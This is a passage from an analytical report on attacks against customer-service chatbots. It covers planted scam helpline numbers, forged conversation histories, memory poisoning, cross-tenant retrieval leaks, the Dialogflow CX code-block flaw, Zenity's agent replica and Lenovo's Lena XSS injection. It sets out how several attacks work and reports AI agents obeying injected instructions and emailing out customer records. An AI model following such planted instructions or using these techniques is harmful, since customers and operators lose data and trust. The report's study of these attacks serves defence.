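However, this attack needs a chatbot that can search the web. In April 2025, the researchers found only 43 chatbots on the most popular plugin with the search tool switched on. The experiment did not test a comment that simply states a false returns period, which would need no tool and would contain no instruction for the tool role to guard against.

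All 11 models date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may behave differently. A later customer-service benchmark, *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but it covers only instructions that a customer types into the chat. Its chatbots had no retrieval, web browsing or tools.

### False helpline numbers on the open web

Real attackers are much better documented on the open web. Scammers plant pages with false customer-service numbers, and AI systems give those numbers to people who ask how to reach an airline or a bank. These systems are general assistants such as ChatGPT, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, which write answers from search results. They are not the companies' own chatbots, and an impersonated airline may have no connection with the system that misleads its customers.

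The method builds on an older trick: scammers push fake pages up the search results. ZeroFox's *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* (2025) describes a campaign in which scammers phrased pages as questions, planted them as PDF files on government and university websites, and repeated the same content on forums such as Goodreads. The repetition makes it look as if several independent sources confirm the number. Graphika, a company that studies online manipulation, found such PDFs on 14 websites that intruders had probably broken into. The files repeated the false numbers along with common search phrases.

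Scammers also build pages of their own. CYJAX, a threat-intelligence company, found more than 154 web addresses that posed as support pages for 14 airlines, including KLM, Delta and Lufthansa. All the pages were on a free hosting service and contained only unstyled text, which software can easily collect. CYJAX thinks this was probably meant to help search engines pick them up. The pages are evidence that somebody planted false phone numbers, but not that an assistant repeated them.

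In December 2025, Aurascape reported what it believed was the first real campaign to make AI systems recommend scam airline phone numbers. ZeroFox had described a very similar campaign that July, so that claim is doubtful, but the two companies agree on how the method works. Both sell security services and have an interest in drawing attention to such threats.

The scale is hard to judge. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (September 2026) reports that three Israeli researchers detected active attacks on 374 well-known brands, with thousands of new posts every day. Some posts put emojis and unusual characters into the phone numbers to get past filters, but AI systems could still read the numbers. The figure of 374 is the researchers' own count of targeted brands, and it doesn't measure how likely someone who asks an assistant for an airline's number is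 to get a false one.

That chance may also vary from one attempt to the next. OpenAI closed the researchers' report as "not reproducible", saying that a model's replies differ between queries. Google classed misleading AI answers as outside its reward programme for security flaws. Most of the affected companies that replied said the problem was not theirs to solve because nobody had breached their own systems.

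A few answers can be traced to a particular planted page. Travel Noire's *Scammers Are Manipulating Google's AI Search Results To Target Travelers* reports on an investigation by consumer columnist Michelle Couch-Friedman. When she searched for help with a Swiss International Air Lines flight, Google's AI Mode cited a fertility clinic's hacked website and recommended a supposed escalation line that led to scammers. Another result drew on a hacked page of the University of California, Merced. A government or university address did not guarantee that the number was genuine.

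Couch-Friedman's own account, The Points Guy's *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (2026), describes how Marcia Hannon called such a number when she needed to change a Swiss flight for a group of six. The number on her tickets was disconnected, and she had waited more than an hour in the airline's online chat. She then called a number that Google displayed, and the man who answered had her sign a card authorisation. American Express flagged the resulting $4,500 charge as suspicious and did not approve it. It is not clear whether the number came from an AI answer or an ordinary search result.

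Removing a planted page may not stop AI systems from using its false information. Rutgers University deleted fraudulent files after Couch-Friedman alerted it, but the Israeli researchers told Globes that stored copies, for example on archive.org, can still supply the false numbers. The organisation hosting the file also often has no reason to look for it. Couch-Friedman describes files written for Google's software and hidden from the people who run the website.

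The same approach works for download links. Microsoft (2026) reported a campaign to install software that secretly uses other people's computers to generate cryptocurrency. Victims found the malicious download sites through search results and conversations with AI chatbots.

*ChatGPT Caught Recommending “Products” That Are Just Scams*, by Landymore, describes a less certain case, in which ChatGPT recommended fake copies of the website of Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag retailer. An employee of Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, suggested that someone might have poisoned the model's training data. The explanation may be simpler. The retailer had gone into administration in January 2026 and no longer had an official website, so a search for its handbags could not find a genuine shop page. Landymore also mentions a BBC journalist who got ChatGPT to describe him as a champion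 hot-dog eater by writing a single blog post, which probably had little or no competition from other pages.

A company's own chatbot can pick up such pages if it searches the open web. A chatbot that answers only from the company's website avoids pages elsewhere, but intruders could still plant a page on that website. The scraper could then collect the false number along with the text that staff wrote.

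## Misleading the chatbot through the conversation

Anyone who can open the chat window can add text to the chatbot's context without planting a review or a web page. But unlike a planted review, a falsehood typed into the chat normally affects only that chat.

A typed message can still reach other people if the software stores it and later retrieves it for someone else, as it may with old support tickets. It can also reach them through a tool that acts outside the chat, such as one that messages staff. If a reply contains code, that code may also run in the browser of a support agent who opens the transcript.

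OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025) describes a serious flaw of this type in Lena, Lenovo's customer-service chatbot. Researchers found that an attacker could use it to steal session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in to a website. The attack combined prompt injection with cross-site scripting, which lets an outsider's code run on a company's web page. Lenovo has since fixed the flaw.

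### False premises, claimed authority and direct prompt injection

A false premise is an untrue statement that a question takes for granted. A customer might write that she bought her bottle under the shop's 90-day returns policy and ask how to send it back. Her message contains no instruction that conflicts with the operator's, so the instruction hierarchy does not apply. If the software has retrieved the real policy, the model can compare its return period with the 90 days she mentioned. If she refers instead to a promise that an employee made on the phone, the context probably contains nothing to check it against.

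A sender can also claim authority, for example by posing as the shop's manager or an engineer. The model cannot verify this either. But the claim doesn't change the message's role, so it is still a user message and should not override the operator's instructions.

In direct prompt injection, an attacker gives the chatbot a new instruction, often while claiming authority. In their main tests, Kaya and colleagues used texts that announced maintenance work or an official update and then gave the chatbot a new task. In a smaller test, they tried telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. This worked least often, probably because companies train their models to resist such a familiar trick.

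### What the sender gains

If nobody else sees the chatbot's answer, the user needs another reason to mislead it. One is to get a screenshot that embarrasses the operator, as happened to a Chevrolet dealer and the delivery company DPD. Another is to get a promise of a discount, but the discount is worth money only if the operator chooses or is required to honour it. A checkout that calculates the price itself will charge the normal amount regardless of what the chatbot promised.

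Misleading a chatbot can also give a visitor free computing, a less visible benefit. The operator pays for every reply, so a visitor who gets a shop's chatbot to write software is using a commercial model at the shop's expense. Kaya and colleagues point out that criminals have already hijacked companies' cloud-based models and resold access to them. In *Wild Chatbots*, an earlier poster from the same project, Landerer, Martinez and colleagues suggest that an attacker could combine many vulnerable chatbots into a general-purpose service.

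A sender can gain more if the chatbot has tools. By April 2025, 42 chatbots on the most popular plugin used tools that their operators had built. Judging by their names and descriptions, some of these tools could look up orders, read databases or help recover passwords. The UCSB team did not try to misuse them, because that could have changed real systems.

An attacker may also want the system prompt because it shows what the operator has told the chatbot to refuse. On small sites, however, most prompts are close to published templates, so they usually contain little that is secret.

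### Forging the conversation history

A visitor who can alter the conversation record can do more to mislead the chatbot than one who can only type into the chat. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026), a paper on protecting conversation histories, explains that the model has no memory of its own to check the record against.

Three of the 17 plugins in the UCSB study keep a connection open during the chat, and the server keeps the record of the conversation. The other 14 send each message as a separate web request, and eight of these rely on the record sent by the visitor's browser without checking it.

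A visitor could therefore edit the request before it reached the server. He could change the chatbot's earlier replies or add messages that nobody had sent, and give each added message any message role. The software then added the operator's system prompt and any retrieved passages, and passed everything to the model.

All eight plugins accepted forged assistant messages, and seven also accepted forged system messages. A forged assistant message can make it look as if the chatbot has already agreed to a refund. A forged system message gives the model a second set of instructions with the same rank as the operator's, which remain in the context.

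An attacker can get around the instruction hierarchy, even when the model follows it, by changing a message's label from "user" to "system". Text that the model would have refused then looks legitimate. Training the model to respect the hierarchy more strictly would not solve this problem, and might even make it more likely to follow a forged system message.

The operator would also have trouble finding out what had happened. None of the eight plugins showed forged messages in its own logs, and the operator could find them in the model supplier's logs for only three. With the other five, the operator would see a strange answer but not the forged messages that led to it, and could easily mistake the attack for a hallucination.

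### Forged histories on live sites

Kaya and colleagues tested the attack on 300 randomly chosen sites that used the most popular plugin. They tried to make each chatbot reveal its system prompt, which companies generally train their models to withhold. For comparison, they also asked for the prompt without changing the chatbot's real greeting.

The plain request succeeded on 1% of the sites. A forged system message that told the chatbot to reveal its instructions succeeded on 56%, and a forged assistant message succeeded on 55%. At least one method worked on 219 of the 300 sites, or 73%.

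The researchers couldn't see the real prompts, so they counted a reply as a success if at least three sentences looked like a system prompt. A model could have invented such sentences, but most of the recovered prompts were probably genuine, since 31% were exact copies of known templates and many others were close to one.

The increase from 1% to 56% also overstates the effect of the forged role, because the attack differed from the plain request in its persuasive wording as well as its role. In a fairer comparison, the team put the same instructions under each role in its simulated water-bottle shop, and the forged role still made a large difference. With a hardened system prompt, OpenAI's five models revealed the prompt in an average of 6.0 out of ten runs when the instructions came in a forged system message, 2.6 when they came in a forged assistant message, and none when they came in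 an ordinary user message.

### The coding task in the simulated shop

The team then tried to make the simulated shop's chatbot write a short computer program. They used the same 11 models as in the planted-comment experiment and again ran each combination ten times. They tested the unhardened and hardened system prompts, along with a third version that explicitly banned coding.

The table gives the average number of successes in ten runs. Only OpenAI's models accept an additional system message during a conversation, so the first three columns compare the roles on those five models alone.

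| System prompt | Forged system message, OpenAI | Forged assistant message, OpenAI | User message, OpenAI | Forged assistant message, all 11 models | User message, all 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhardened | 9.8 | 5.2 | 0 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Hardened | 6.2 | 2.2 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Hardened, with a ban on coding | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

With the unhardened prompt, OpenAI's models never wrote the program when the instructions came in a user message, but almost always did when they came in a forged system message. The average of 1.0 for user messages across all 11 models comes almost entirely from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which complied every time. Kaya and colleagues write that these attacks succeeded about 20% of the time, but their results average 10%.

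More specific system prompts made forged system messages much less successful, although operators can only ban misuse they anticipate. The general instruction to refuse unrelated tasks lowered the success rate from 9.8 to 6.2, and the explicit ban lowered it to 2.4.

Hardening the system prompt did not protect tools. In another test, the chatbot could notify staff on Slack, a workplace messaging service, when a customer mentioned certain topics. The attacker tried to make it post a suspicious link to a channel the whole company could read. When the attacker put the instructions in an ordinary user message, the attack worked on average in 3.7 of ten runs with the unhardened prompt and 3.8 with the hardened one. When the attacker used a forged assistant message, the average rose from 4.8 with the unhardened prompt to 6.7 with the hardened one.

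When the instructions came in a user message, all three Google models posted the link in every run, as did Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. OpenAI's models almost never did. This attack affects people outside the sender's chat, because employees would see the link in a message from their own company's system. Ten of the live chatbots the researchers found in April 2025 had the Slack tool switched on.

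### The suppliers' responses

The researchers reported the forgery problem to the suppliers of all eight plugins in October 2024, and four replied within three days. By December, the supplier of the most popular plugin had moved message handling to its server and introduced stricter default prompts. The new prompts prohibited coding, probably because customers had reported real abuse. The live tests relied on the flaw this supplier fixed, so the 56% figure doesn't describe its chatbots since then.

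The supplier of the second most popular plugin acknowledged the problem but did not fix it, because some customers' setups need to modify messages. Its software now logs a warning when it detects a forged message. The other six suppliers either did not reply or had not fixed the problem when the study ended. The seven plugins that were still vulnerable served about 5,700 sites in April 2025.

The flaw had gone unnoticed for nearly two years, although security researchers had examined some of the software closely. The two most popular WordPress plugins in the study each had more than ten ordinary web vulnerabilities on public record.

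### The Eurostar chatbot

Eurostar, which runs trains between Britain and mainland Europe, had built checks into its chatbot, but a visitor could still alter the conversation history. Ross Donald of Pen Test Partners, a British security company, found the problem in 2025. Willing (2025) quotes his findings at length in *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*.

The browser sent the whole conversation to Eurostar's server with each new message. A filter checked the new message for forbidden content, and a message that passed received a cryptographic signature, a code that can show whether anyone has changed the text. But the server verified only the latest message's signature, so Donald could send a harmless last message and rewrite the earlier ones, which went to the model without another check. Eurostar's design was more careful than that of the eight plugins, but it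 was open to much the same attack.

Donald used this to obtain the chatbot's system prompt and the name of the underlying model. He also made the chatbot return HTML, the code used to build web pages, and the chat window displayed it without removing anything dangerous. An attacker could have put a phishing link or a harmful script into what looked like an answer from Eurostar.

The server also accepted made-up conversation and message IDs, even a simple word in place of the usual long code. Donald warned that an attacker might combine these flaws to run a script from one conversation in another customer's chat. He did not test this, and Eurostar's rules for outside researchers would not have allowed him to try to access other customers' conversations.

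Eurostar disputed that customers had been at risk. It told City AM that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that a login protected all customer data. Donald's account is consistent with this. He reached no other customer's data, and his altered replies could affect only him, as Hackaday (2026) notes. City AM's headline, *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, therefore overstates what the tests showed. TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats* likewise raises the possible theft of customer data before explaining that the chatbot had no connection to that data.

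mldangelo, a blogger who works on Promptfoo, a tool for testing the security of language models, argues that most of the findings were not vulnerabilities at all. Donald had not read anyone else's data, performed an unauthorised action or run code in another person's browser. System prompts need not be secret either, since Anthropic and xAI publish some of theirs. The blogger considers the unfiltered HTML a real but minor bug, and regards the rest mainly as sensible improvements to make.

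This is a fair description of what Donald demonstrated. Eurostar's chatbot had no tools, so someone who got past the filter could do little except change their own conversation. The UCSB tests show why the same weakness would matter more in a chatbot that can act on a company's systems. Donald, too, was mainly concerned that Eurostar might later connect the chatbot to bookings or personal accounts.

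The two companies also quarrelled over how Eurostar handled the report. Pen Test Partners e-mailed its findings on 11 June 2025 and followed up a week later, but received no reply. On 7 July, it contacted Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn, according to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*. Eurostar directed the researchers to its reporting programme, which they had already used, and later told them it had no record of their report. Eurostar had outsourced the programme in the meantime.

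According to Pen Test Partners, a Eurostar security executive also suggested that further attempts to draw attention to the problem could look like blackmail. Donald replied that Pen Test Partners had made no threat. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) reports that Eurostar later acknowledged overlooking the first e-mail. However, Eurostar told City AM that it had dealt with the issues promptly.

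Pen Test Partners published its findings on 22 December 2025. Willing writes that the company confirmed beforehand that the flaws were fixed, but also quotes Donald as unsure whether Eurostar had fully fixed them all.

### False statements in stored memory

A falsehood can persist after the conversation ends if the chatbot has long-term memory. The software writes notes from what people type, stores them, and puts the relevant ones into the context of later conversations. This works much like retrieval from a knowledge base, except that the documents come from users' messages.

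*Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's* (Atkins, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of such a memory at Macquarie University in Australia. The researchers used BlenderBot 2, an experimental Meta chatbot made for casual conversation. After each message, one model determined whether to store a note and, if so, wrote it as a summary. Before each reply, the software ranked the stored notes by relevance and gave the top five to the model that wrote the reply.

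The chatbot was more likely to make a note of a statement that came with a personal detail. When the researchers entered 7,178 statements from a collection of news and rumours about COVID-19, it made notes for only 5% of them. When they put a remark about a favourite ice cream in front of each statement, it made notes for 93%. Someone who wants the chatbot to remember a falsehood can therefore attach it to an unrelated personal remark.

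The team next combined 15 false statements with ten personal remarks. Of the 150 combinations, 114 (76%) produced a note that contained the falsehood. The researchers kept only these 114. They entered each one five times, so that copies of it could fill all five places, and then added a long stretch of unrelated conversation. Finally, they asked a question about the subject, as an unsuspecting user might.

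| BlenderBot 2 setting | False answers without the planted note | False answers with the planted note |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 13.3% | 59.4% |
| Memory and internet search | 20.3% | 50.8% |

These percentages leave out the attempts where the chatbot didn't store the falsehood. With memory alone, the chance that a planted statement was both stored and repeated would be about 0.76 × 59.4%, or 45%. One researcher judged all the replies, so the figures depend on that person's view of what counted as a false answer.

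The wording of the question greatly affected how often the chatbot gave the planted answer. When the researchers asked directly whether Area 51, a secret US military base, contained aliens, the chatbot gave that answer 4% of the time with memory alone and never with internet search. When they asked what people knew about Area 51, it did so 84% of the time with memory alone and 74% with internet search. If a shop's chatbot behaved the same way, a customer who asked how long she had to return an item would be more likely to get a planted figure than one who asked whether that figure was correct.

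BlenderBot 3, the next version, had a filter that apparently blocked the well-known falsehoods from the first test. The team could still make it remember claims they had invented. A false returns period would probably get past such a filter too, since it would not appear on any list of common misinformation.

The attacker needs either brief access to the victim's chatbot or a chatbot that shares one memory among many users. The researchers mention customer service as a possible use for shared memory, but they did not test a customer-service chatbot, and no commercial product used BlenderBot 2. Conor Atkins, the lead researcher, said in iTnews' *Australian researchers plant false memories in chatbots* that other companies would probably adopt a similar design and that any chatbot that creates memories from users' messages could have the same problem.

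In February, security researchers at Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were trying to plant advertising in the memories of personal assistants such as Copilot and ChatGPT. A company puts a button on its website that offers an AI summary of the page. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a request for the summary already filled in. The request also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this, it may favour the company in later conversations.

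Over 60 days, the team found 50 different requests of this type in links from e-mail traffic. Some were meant to store complete marketing texts. The requests came from 31 real businesses in fields that included finance, health and law. One of the businesses sold security services. Freely available, ready-made software for adding such buttons probably helped the practice spread.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how often an assistant stored or repeated the claim. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and several previously reported attacks on Copilot no longer worked. Microsoft sells both Copilot and security software, so it has a commercial interest in how people see the threat and its defences.

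In a personal assistant, the stored claim affects only the person who clicked the button. A company's help chatbot could pass one visitor's falsehood to another in this way only if many customers shared its memory. A falsehood could also spread through old conversations in the chatbot's knowledge base. Kaya and colleagues found live chatbots that revealed past customer-service exchanges, so some operators had evidently given their chatbots such material. The researchers did not test whether a customer could plant a false statement in it that would reach others.

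## How chatbots disclose other companies' and customers' information

An old support conversation in a chatbot's knowledge base can cause harm even if everything in it is true. It might contain a customer's address or a price the company agreed with her alone, and if the chatbot repeats either to someone else, it reveals private information.

A chatbot that mentions another company often reveals nothing private. It may have named a well-known competitor or confused two companies with similar names. It breaches confidentiality between companies only if it reveals the private records of another company that shares the same system. To tell these cases apart, investigators have to find out where the information came from and whether the recipient could have found it without the chatbot.

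### Competitors and companies with similar names

Models learn about well-known companies in training. If a customer asks a water bottle shop's chatbot for alternatives, it may recommend Hydro Flask and describe its products without access to Hydro Flask's systems. The shop may not like this, but the chatbot hasn't disclosed anything confidential. The same is true if it found the information through a web search.

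A detailed answer doesn't prove a leak, because a model can invent a plausible price list or invoice. The only way to confirm or rule out a leak is to compare the answer with the other company's real records.

In 2025, an employee of Australia's Commonwealth Bank gave a customer the wrong company's phone number. The customer wanted Secretlab, which makes gaming chairs, but got the number of Secret Lab, a game studio in Tasmania. SmartCompany's *CBA Employee's ChatGPT Error Connects Customers to Wrong Business* (2025) reports that the employee had looked up the number in the public version of ChatGPT.

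The bank called this a mistake and said that using ChatGPT for such searches was not part of its process. It also said the number was public and no confidential information had left its systems. Paris Buttfield-Addison, a co-founder of the studio, disagreed. According to a post on hey.paris, the number belongs to one of the studio's directors, and the studio uses it for its own account with the bank. In the studio's view, the bank had therefore disclosed one customer's personal information to another.

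According to Buttfield-Addison, the bank's complaints specialist later got the same number from ChatGPT on her own phone. This suggests that ChatGPT confused two similar names and that the number didn't come from the bank's records. Whether the bank broke Australian privacy rules is a separate question.

SmartCompany also reports that the studio received more than 60 misdirected calls over several months. One employee's search can hardly explain them all. The studio learned of the bank's role by asking one caller, and some of the others may have asked ChatGPT themselves.

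### The Sage Copilot case

Sage Copilot is an AI assistant in the accounting software that Sage sells to small and medium-sized businesses. In January 2025, it apparently showed some customers information about other businesses. Landymore, in *Accounting Firm’s AI Caught Telling Customers About Each Others’ Financial Records*, relays a report by the technology news site The Register, which had a source who said that a customer asked for a list of recent invoices and the assistant drew on other customers' accounts as well as the customer's own. As reported, the request was ordinary and involved no attack.

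A Sage spokesperson confirmed a "minor issue" in which the assistant showed "unrelated business information" to a very small number of customers, but denied that it had exposed any invoices. Sage took the assistant, which was still in early access, offline for several hours and said it had fixed the problem.

IsDown's *Outage in Sage* (2025), a copy of Sage's status notices, shows that customers in the UK and Ireland could not use Sage Copilot on Monday 13 January between 11:50 and 17:47. This was probably the same interruption, although the notices don't mention a cause or a problem with data.

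Real business information therefore seems to have reached the wrong customers, but there is no report that anyone stole or misused it. Sage did not say whose information it was. If it came from another customer's account, the assistant breached that customer's confidentiality even if it showed no invoices.

No primary account gives the technical cause. Landymore attributes such incidents partly to the vast amounts of data used to train models. Training data is unlikely to explain the disclosure of recent invoices, because accounting software would normally fetch those when a customer asks for them. The software may have searched too many accounts or shown one customer an answer stored for another, or someone may have assigned records to the wrong customer.

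### Two tenants in one index

Suppose a supplier runs chatbots for two shops, Alder and Birch, and keeps both shops' passages in one index. Birch's passages include private notes for its sales staff. A visitor to Alder's site asks what discount she would get on 200 bottles, and the software retrieves three passages (k = 3). The scores below are invented.

| Passage | Score | Rank in the whole index | Rank among Alder's passages |
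|---|---|---|---|
| Birch: discounts for trade customers | 0.91 | 1 | – |
| Birch: special price for a hotel chain | 0.88 | 2 | – |
| Alder: discounts on large orders | 0.85 | 3 | 1 |
| Birch: stock reserved for large orders | 0.80 | 4 | – |
| Alder: delivery of large orders | 0.74 | 5 | 2 |
| Alder: payment by invoice | 0.69 | 6 | 3 |

If nothing restricts the search, the model receives two of Birch's private passages and one of Alder's. The search has worked as designed, since Birch's notes closely match the question. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) calls this the relevance–authorization gap, meaning that a search ranks documents by how well they fit the question, regardless of who may read them.

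The supplier can filter the passages before or after the software ranks them. Let D be all the passages in the index and A the ones that Alder's visitors may see. The model then receives

filter before ranking: Topₖ(D ∩ A)

filter after ranking: Topₖ(D) ∩ A

If the software filters before ranking, it searches only Alder's passages and finds the ones about discounts, delivery and payment. If it filters after ranking, it takes the best three passages from the whole index and deletes Birch's two, which leaves only Alder's discount passage.

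Both filters keep Birch's prices away from the model, but filtering after ranking can lose useful passages. It never finds passages that filtering before ranking would miss, because a permitted passage among the best k overall is also among the best k permitted passages. If one more of Birch's passages had scored above 0.85, Alder's chatbot would have received nothing under this method. It might then have told the visitor that it didn't know, or made up a discount.

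The supplier could instead leave the search unrestricted and use the system prompt to tell the model to keep the two shops' information separate. The model would then receive Birch's prices along with an instruction not to use them.

| Method | What the model receives | How Birch's prices could still get out | Effect on Alder's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter before ranking | Three Alder passages | Someone has labelled a Birch passage as Alder's | None |
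| Filter after ranking | One Alder passage | Someone has labelled a Birch passage as Alder's | Some information may be missing |
| Instruction to the model | Two Birch passages and one Alder passage | The model confuses the shops, or a visitor persuades it to ignore the instruction | The chatbot may offer Birch's discount |

### What tests of the filters found

Arceo and Narsing, of the software company Red Hat, created three fictional tenants with 100 documents each. They ran 300 searches in which a user from one tenant asked for another tenant's documents. Without a filter, 98–100% of the searches returned at least one passage the user was not allowed to see, compared with none when a filter was used.

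The rate without a filter is so high because every question in the test asked for another tenant's material. Ordinary customers would trigger a leak less often. The test also counted any such material the search returned, whether or not the model repeated it in its answer.

The researchers also tried 90 prompt injections, such as messages that impersonated someone with more authority. Unfiltered searches returned another tenant's data for 62–80% of them, and filtered searches never did. The filter checks the user's identity, so it doesn't matter how persuasive the message is.

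Filtering after ranking protected the data but made the search almost useless in a large index. The researchers measured Recall@5, the share of the relevant passages that the search returns in its top five. The software fetched five times as many passages as it needed, to make up for those it would have to delete. Recall@5 still fell from 1.000 with 100 passages in the index to 0.100 with 1,000, 0.010 with 10,000 and 0.002 with 50,000. The supplier of the most popular plugin in the UCSB study would have more than 50,000 passages if it kept all its sites in one index and each site had just seven.

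*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems. It cites one in which software that filtered after ranking exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of basic queries. This seems to contradict Arceo and Narsing, who found that the same method leaked nothing. The two studies may have counted leaks at different stages, since the software fetches another tenant's passages before deleting them.

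In another test that Liu and colleagues cite, the database itself enforced the boundary between tenants, and leakage fell from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries, a difference of about two queries. A system that still leaked 0.2% of the time would have about a 14% chance of showing no leaks in 1,000 queries, so this result alone is weak evidence that the change helped.

All these filters depend on correct labels. If an employee of the supplier uploads Birch's price list to Alder's account, the software will treat it as Alder's. Liu and colleagues mention a system that remained vulnerable when 5–10% of its labels were wrong. Software that must infer from the question what is confidential is even less reliable. One such filter caught only about 74% of the cases it should have when users did not name the project they were asking about.

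There is less reason to trust an instruction not to disclose data than a system that keeps the data from the model. Arceo and Narsing assume that a model may leak anything it receives, so they keep unauthorised text out of its context. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* describes a test agent that had access to customer records. A simple prompt injection made it violate its core instruction and disclose several customers' records.

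Checking replies for copied text doesn't solve the problem either, because the model can reveal a fact in different words. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed any wording copied from protected documents. No copied passage of 20 tokens got through, but an attacker who could ask three questions, each adapted to the earlier replies, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Birch's discount is a single number, so a chatbot could easily reveal it without copying a sentence.

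Separate indexes avoid some of these problems. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) notes that Amazon advises suppliers to give each tenant its own index or to filter a shared one by tenant. But tenants with separate indexes can still share other parts of a service. The same review describes experiments in which researchers recovered large parts of other users' questions from a shared service, and warns that this can happen without any explicit bug.

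### A shared platform: Google's Dialogflow CX

Many companies depend on chatbot software run by another company. The UCSB study covered ten plugins that work on any website, and all ten send visitors' messages to the model through the supplier's servers. Kaya and colleagues found these plugins on 12,208 sites in April 2025. A fault at one supplier could therefore expose conversations from many companies, even if each had set up its own chatbot correctly. The study was about prompt injection, so it doesn't show how well these suppliers keep each customer's data separate.

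*Rogue Agent* (July 2026), by Varonis, which sells data-security software, describes a flaw in Dialogflow CX, Google's service for building customer-service chatbots. Developers could add their own code to a chatbot in what Google calls Code Blocks. All the chatbots with Code Blocks in one Google Cloud project ran this code in the same environment, and nothing effectively separated them.

An attacker first needed permission to edit one of these chatbots, and access to the chat window was not enough. Realistically, the attacker had to be a malicious insider or someone who had taken over a developer's account (The Hacker News, 2026).

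From there, the attack had four steps:

1. The attacker added code to the one chatbot they could edit.
2. The code replaced a file that the environment used to run every chatbot's Code Blocks.
3. The altered file ran whenever any of these chatbots used a Code Block. It could read the conversation, send it to an outside server and make the chatbot post a message, such as a request to log in again.
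4. The attacker restored the original code, so the first chatbot looked normal again in Google's console while the altered file went on running.

Customers would have seen the false login request in the usual chat window. The attack didn't have to mislead the model, so nothing the operator wrote in the system prompt could have prevented it.

The flaw exposed chatbots in the same project, and Varonis does not report reaching chatbots in other projects. A company that kept all its chatbots in one project risked exposing its own customers' conversations. The flaw would have leaked data between companies if, for example, an agency had built several clients' chatbots in one project.

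There is no evidence that anyone took real data. Varonis carried out the attack only in its own environment and knew of no real attacks before the fix. Google also had no indication that any customers were affected, according to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*. But Google's logs did not record the change to the file, so a real attack would have been hard to detect. Edits to a chatbot did leave a record, so an operator could still look for unexpected ones.

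Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and fully resolved the problem in June.

### An agent with access to customer records: Zenity's replica

An agent can also disclose records it is allowed to read. In October 2024, Microsoft released a video about a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents without programming. The agent read e-mails from customers, looked up their earlier dealings with McKinsey and forwarded each request to a suitable consultant.

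Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, built a simplified copy of McKinsey's agent and attacked the copy rather than the original. According to Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the copy responded to every e-mail that reached its inbox, whoever had sent it. It had a file listing the employee responsible for each customer, and it could send e-mails and look up records in Salesforce, a widely used customer database.

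The researchers wrote to the agent as an outsider would. Their first e-mails contained instructions that made it reply with the name of its file and a list of its tools, which let them write more specific instructions. Zenity Labs reports that the agent then e-mailed them the whole file, about ten rows, and later dozens of complete customer records, as many as fitted into one message. Nobody at the targeted company would have had to click on anything.

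A filter like the one in the Alder and Birch example might not have stopped this. The agent needed access to every customer's records to do its job, so the database allowed its request. Arceo and Narsing write that agents often use tools with the agent's own access rights instead of those of the person making the request. The sender of the e-mail had no right to see any records, but the agent did, and it could send them to any address.

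The copy of McKinsey's agent was connected to a Salesforce test system, so no real customer data leaked (Mitchell, 2025, *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*). The experiment shows that an agent of this design could leak records, but it doesn't show that McKinsey's agent did, and McKinsey's version may have had protections that the copy lacked.

Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix on 24 April and paid Zenity $8,000. After the fix, the original e-mails no longer worked. Zenity's tests suggested that Microsoft had mainly added a filter that recognises prompt injections, and Zenity warned that differently worded ones could still succeed.

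Mitchell also reports Zenity's claim that more than 3,500 public-facing agents were open to similar attacks. Mitchell doesn't explain how Zenity reached this number, and an agent that is open to prompt injection may not have customer records to disclose.

### Output that runs as code: Lenovo's Lena

The attack on Lenovo's chatbot Lena obtained information that was never available to the model. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes how the news site's researchers carried it out with a single message of about 400 characters. The message began with an ordinary question about a laptop, followed by instructions to write the answer in HTML and include an image from an address that didn't exist.

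The chatbot complied, and the chat window treated its reply as part of the web page. When the browser failed to load the image, it ran an instruction attached to the image, which sent the user's session cookies to the researchers' server. At first, this affected only the browser of the person who had typed the message.

But Lenovo's server had saved the reply in the conversation history. If the attacker asked to speak to a person, a support agent would open the same conversation, and the code would run again in the agent's browser. The attacker could then receive the agent's session cookie and use it to log in as that agent without a password. Cybernews warned that this could give the attacker access to other customers' live chats and possibly past ones.

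The cookie was in the browser, not in the model's context, so a filter on the knowledge base would not have prevented the leak. The model only wrote the code that made the browser send the cookie. Displaying the reply as plain text in the chat window could have prevented this.

The researchers captured session cookies, but they do not report using an agent's cookie to log in or reading any customer's conversation. They also suggested that an attacker might be able to run commands on Lenovo's systems, but they did not try this. *Lenovo's Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information* (Fisher, 2025) found nothing to suggest that criminals had reached customer data. Lenovo also said it had no evidence of stolen customer data, according to *Lenovo Fixes CX Chatbot After it was Found leaking Sensitive Data* (Ammachchi). The "sensitive" information in both headlines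 was session cookies, not customer records.

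## Wrong and off-brand answers on record, and what caused them

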